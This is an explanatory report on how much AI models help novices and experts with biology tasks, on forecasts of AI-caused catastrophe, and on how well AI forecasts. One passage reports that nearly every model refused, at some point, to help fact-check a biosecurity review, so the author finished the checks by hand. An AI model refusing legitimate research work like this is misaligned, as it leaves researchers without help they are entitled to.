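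The newest models still make mistakes when they plan laboratory work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published procedures during real experiments. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. A mistake that loses marks may not ruin an experiment, but a beginner might not know which mistakes would.

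### Much larger uplift on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much greater uplift on computer-based tasks, from models of about the same generation. Beginners attempted eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the sets without AI, and the beginners with AI beat them on three.

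This strongly suggests that the models of 2025 could help beginners with some tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is probably right, but physical work was not the only difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues gave people written problems that they could pass straight to a model, whereas Active Site's participants had to work out for themselves what to ask, and one wrong answer could waste days of work.

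Many of the computer-based problems also came from benchmarks on which AI already did well, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Models working alone often did better than beginners using them. The study therefore largely measured how much of a model's ability beginners managed to use.

The study was also less rigorous than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific or technical background did most of the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, usually did one longer task each. An uplift of about four is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the exact figure might not hold for other people or questions.

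The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar result for planning. People without a scientific background wrote instructions for a virology experiment, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set. If 20% of people had succeeded without AI, for example, about 54% would have succeeded with it, making them about 2.7 times as likely to succeed, not 4.7 times.

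The institute is more positive than Active Site about whether AI helps beginners with practical work. It says that beginners in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rate for beginners without AI, so it is unclear how many of them needed it. The heavier users may also just have been more determined.

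### Forecasts for a repeat of the trial

After learning the result, most of Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their expectations for future trials. The median forecaster expected 7% of AI users to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The 2026 figure is barely above the 6.6% success rate of people who had no AI in the original trial.

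The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%. This range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, not how certain the result is. In a group of 77, one extra success would raise the rate by 1.3 percentage points, which is most of the width of that range. Even if the true rate were 7%, chance could easily produce two successes or nine. The forecasters may have anchored on the 2025 result, which they had just seen. They also answered before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often the models' advice had been wrong.

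Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial, and Righetti wants such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. By Righetti's count, four leading models came out while it was under way. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September 2026, still relied on the 2025 trial for its evidence about beginners' laboratory work.

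Repeating the study with the same number of people could not reliably detect the progress forecasters expected, because the difference between 7% and 11% is only about three people. But it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points over people without AI, Righetti's example of a result that would matter for policy.

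## How far present forecasts can date AI uplift

The forecasts for a repeat of Active Site's trial are among the few that give years for uplift itself. They put the share of AI users completing the core tasks at 7% with 2026 models and 11% in 2030. These success rates are for two chosen years and don't show when uplift would become dangerous. Two newer sets of forecasts extend as far as 2100, but they estimate the probability of harm rather than uplift.

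People made one set of forecasts in the ninth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. AI models made the other for the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. Both sets include the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. The first and last rows below come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the other two come from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

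| Median forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, with no assumption about AI progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute describes the difference in risk between the two scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio is more than twelve by 2030.

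The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming the event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

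This event could be anything from a critical infrastructure failure to the deliberate use of AI as a weapon, and a single transport accident might kill 50 people. The institute's summary of the survey gives no separate figure for biology, so a client can learn little from it about pathogens.

### Four AI models as a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects probability forecasts from several AI models every week and publishes the median. It uses the models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of performance on many benchmarks, with no more than one from each model family. At launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation.

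For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so the remaining two must both have been at least 4.5%. Opus 5's forecast was slightly below the human experts' 2%, and the other three were more than twice the experts' figure.

The models' forecast of 0.47% for 2030 is close to the experts' 0.3%, but it only weakly confirms the experts' forecast. The models could have found the experts' forecasts online. All four models also came from two companies, which probably trained them on much of the same material. The models' forecast may also change without any news about risk, because a newly released model can replace one of the four.

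The dashboard also has forecasts for human-caused epidemics at several levels of harm, but they are hard to compare with earlier forecasts because the definitions differ. One of AIRO's levels is 100,000 deaths, an equivalent amount of illness, or $220 billion in damage. The institute's 2025 panel counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, and Parry and colleagues' forecasters counted those with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. An epidemic that killed 20,000 people and caused $300 billion in damage would count only for AIRO. AIRO also adds up the harm from separate incidents. Its epidemic figures should therefore be higher than the earlier ones for the same period, even if the models and the human forecasters would give the same probability under the same definition.

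### Why a probability of harm gives no date

Suppose a catastrophe requires a capability that AI does not yet have. One expert gives the capability a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and the catastrophe a 0.5% chance of happening by then if it does. Another gives the capability only a 3% chance of arriving by 2030, but the catastrophe a 10% chance if it does. Both would put the overall chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, although the first expects the capability by then and the second thinks that very unlikely.

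The experts' median forecasts imply a risk of about 0.07% a year until the end of 2030 and about 0.085% a year for the next two decades. This rate is nearly constant, so it doesn't point to a year when they expect the danger to begin.

The AI models' forecasts were 0.01% for the next twelve months and 0.47% by the end of 2030, which implies that the yearly risk is about fourteen times as high after the first year (or anywhere from nine to nearly thirty times, if the 0.01% is rounded). The forecasts apparently reflect a change coming soon. AI could become more capable, more people could use it, or companies could give it more control, and the change might have nothing to do with biology.

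AIRO does forecast capability. In September 2026 the models' median forecast for the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2027 was 176. When each model instead assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, the forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. But the index measures general ability, and a score of 176 doesn't correspond to any known amount of help for a beginner in a wet lab.

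### How good AI models are at forecasting

Forecasts from a team of superforecasters may cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). AI forecasts are much cheaper and faster, and they are now about as accurate on ordinary short-range questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute measures this with ForecastBench, a benchmark with two types of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and market questions come from prediction platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several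 models' forecasts. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.14 for Google DeepMind's system and 0.41 for Cassi's, and 0.41 is hardly any evidence of a difference in accuracy.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the comparison. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on the later questions that AI systems answered. The institute accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

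Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. The institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices supplied with the questions. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, compared ForecastBench's entrants with those prices. Of the 527 entrants by 11 August, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after Dominus adjusted for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. Doing well on market questions may therefore depend largely on staying close to an already accurate price, and a question about AI uplift in a wet lab is unlikely to come with one.

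Metaculus avoids some of these problems by running tournaments where professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, and by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. Metaculus (2026) reports that in spring 2026 a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

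*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer the gap between the team of professionals and the team of the ten best AI systems was only 0.26 points. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, compared with nine in the spring. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the ten best and trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding more AI forecasters does not automatically help.

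Some sceptics have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now works with an AI forecasting company and thinks AI is close to human performance. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest.

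This record doesn't automatically apply to AIRO. The systems at parity on ForecastBench came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, whereas AIRO's four models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so this difference may not last long. The difference between ForecastBench's questions and AIRO's matters more.

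### Questions that AI forecasters haven't mastered

The Metaculus questions in spring 2026 were about events such as Tesla's first-quarter car deliveries, and all of them resolved by May. ForecastBench has some longer-range questions, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) noted early that year that they had not yet resolved. For both AI systems and people, good results over a few months are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2050.

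Tests the size of the spring comparison with professionals, which used 99 questions, are also too small to check very low probabilities. If events that forecasters put at 0.47% happened 0.3% of the time, detecting the difference would take about 4,000 independent resolved questions.

Alexander, who spoke to people at the institute, writes that when it tested AI models about a year earlier, they were significantly less accurate on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand the condition. In November 2026 the specialists thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and they expected it to improve gradually. AIRO's factor of 1.42 is a conditional forecast.

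Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on to observe the effect a forecaster tried to predict, which they can't do with real events.

AI progress seems to be unusually hard for both people and AI systems to forecast. Alexander argues that leading forecasters have underestimated it every year. For example, he cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. One example proves little, and some of the experts he mentions deny that AI is especially hard to forecast. But Metaculus's instructions to its own AI forecasters may show one cause. Metaculus tells them to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly, which is good advice for most subjects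 but not for benchmark scores.

Forecasts of AI's forecasting ability have varied widely too. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger wrote when superforecasters were still ahead, quoted two predictions of when AI would match top human forecasters. Nate Silver, a statistician, expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and Tyler Cowen, an economist, one or two. Cowen was much closer. In the panel's survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. The institute announced likely parity five months later, but the question seems to require a clear win.

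Biology adds a practical difficulty because models refuse some requests about it. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes using AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner finished the checks by hand. An AI forecaster that runs into the same refusals might base its answer on less evidence than a human expert would.

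A contest called Outbreak Open should provide a more relevant test. Its announcement, *Join our next forecasting round*, describes 25 live questions on health security, with an AI model competing against human experts. The organisers say they don't know how the model will do. Twenty-five questions are too few to detect a small difference in skill, but they could show whether AI is far behind in this field.

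### Why uplift itself is hard to date

Better forecasters, human or artificial, would still have to agree on what counts as uplift. In 2025, o3 matched a group of top virologists on a written test, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners without it, and Active Site found no significant uplift in a laboratory. Someone could argue that uplift arrived in 2025 or that it had not yet arrived, depending on which kind of test they used as the threshold.

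The date also depends on who uses the model. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a written planning exercise with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic got a clearer result from a similar exercise in 2026. Biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully workable.

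That is an uplift of 1.7, well below the beginners' fourfold gain on the computer-based tasks, but people who score 0.37 unaided reach full marks at an uplift of 2.7. Experts may therefore be unable to reach a threshold stated as a multiple. The same problem can arise with beginners. Epoch AI noticed that Anthropic's threshold for Claude Opus 4 was a fivefold uplift, although people without AI had scored 25% in the trial. Reaching the threshold would have required a score of 125%, which is possible only if the scale went beyond 100%.

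These tests of trained biologists were all on paper. As of mid-2026, nobody had published a wet-lab trial of how much AI helps trained scientists, so forecasters have no laboratory result to start from when dating that uplift. Results from beginners are a poor substitute, because a scientist may spot a model's mistake that would delay a beginner by a week, but may also need the model's help less.

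Trials of beginners also give only rough dates. If a second trial in 2027 found a large uplift, any model released since mid-2025 could have been the first to provide it. More frequent trials would narrow the range, but developers release new models faster than anyone has managed to run a trial.

Forecasters outside the companies also see only part of the evidence. Meta reported in 2025 that it had run an uplift trial with beginners, but gave no results. Anthropic at first held back its Mythos model from general release, so most outsiders couldn't try it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since detailed results could be hazardous. But it means an outside expert can't always tell whether a company found no uplift or found some and didn't publish it. Two equally skilled forecasters may therefore give different dates only because one has seen unpublished results.

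### Dates or measured triggers

With so many obstacles, a client might tie each safeguard to a test result instead of a date. Anthropic and OpenAI already do something like this, since their policies call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. Righetti offers a way to estimate what is at stake, also without predicting a date, by converting a measured level of capability into a yearly risk.

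The events of 2025 support this approach. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards that year after testing their own models. A company that had relied on the institute's virology forecasts would have acted years too late.

But a trigger works only if somebody runs the test in time. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in February 2024, but SecureBio did not publish results showing that it outperformed two-thirds of virologists until April 2025. A trigger can also fail because the test is too weak. If a safeguard required statistically significant uplift, a trial the size of Active Site's would probably fail to trigger it even if AI nearly doubled beginners' success rate. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided this problem in 2025 by acting as a precaution, so their decisions relied on judgement as well as measurement.

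Planners who want dates object that some precautions take years. A company can add a filter to a model shortly before release, but a government that wants new laboratories, trained staff or a stockpile of medical supplies has to start long before a test result would trigger the work. If the work takes four years and there is a 20% chance that the capability arrives within that time, waiting for the trigger means accepting a 20% chance of being late. Even a rough probability helps planners with that decision, if they know how rough it is.

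The two sides are therefore partly talking about different precautions. Some take a few months to put in place, so a client needs to know only whether the next model or two might cross a threshold. Forecasters have a tested record over a few months, though it is weaker on AI than on other subjects. Other precautions take years and need a longer forecast, but the record of such forecasts is thin and includes large errors in both directions. A measured trigger can't replace a long-range forecast, but regular measurements could show early that one was going wrong.

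Some planners need to estimate when governments will react to AI, as well as when AI will reach particular capabilities. The panel's median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Some experts who expected an early restriction argued that Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos showed that AI had already reached a dangerous threshold. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not resolve the question as yes, because Anthropic had already released both models.
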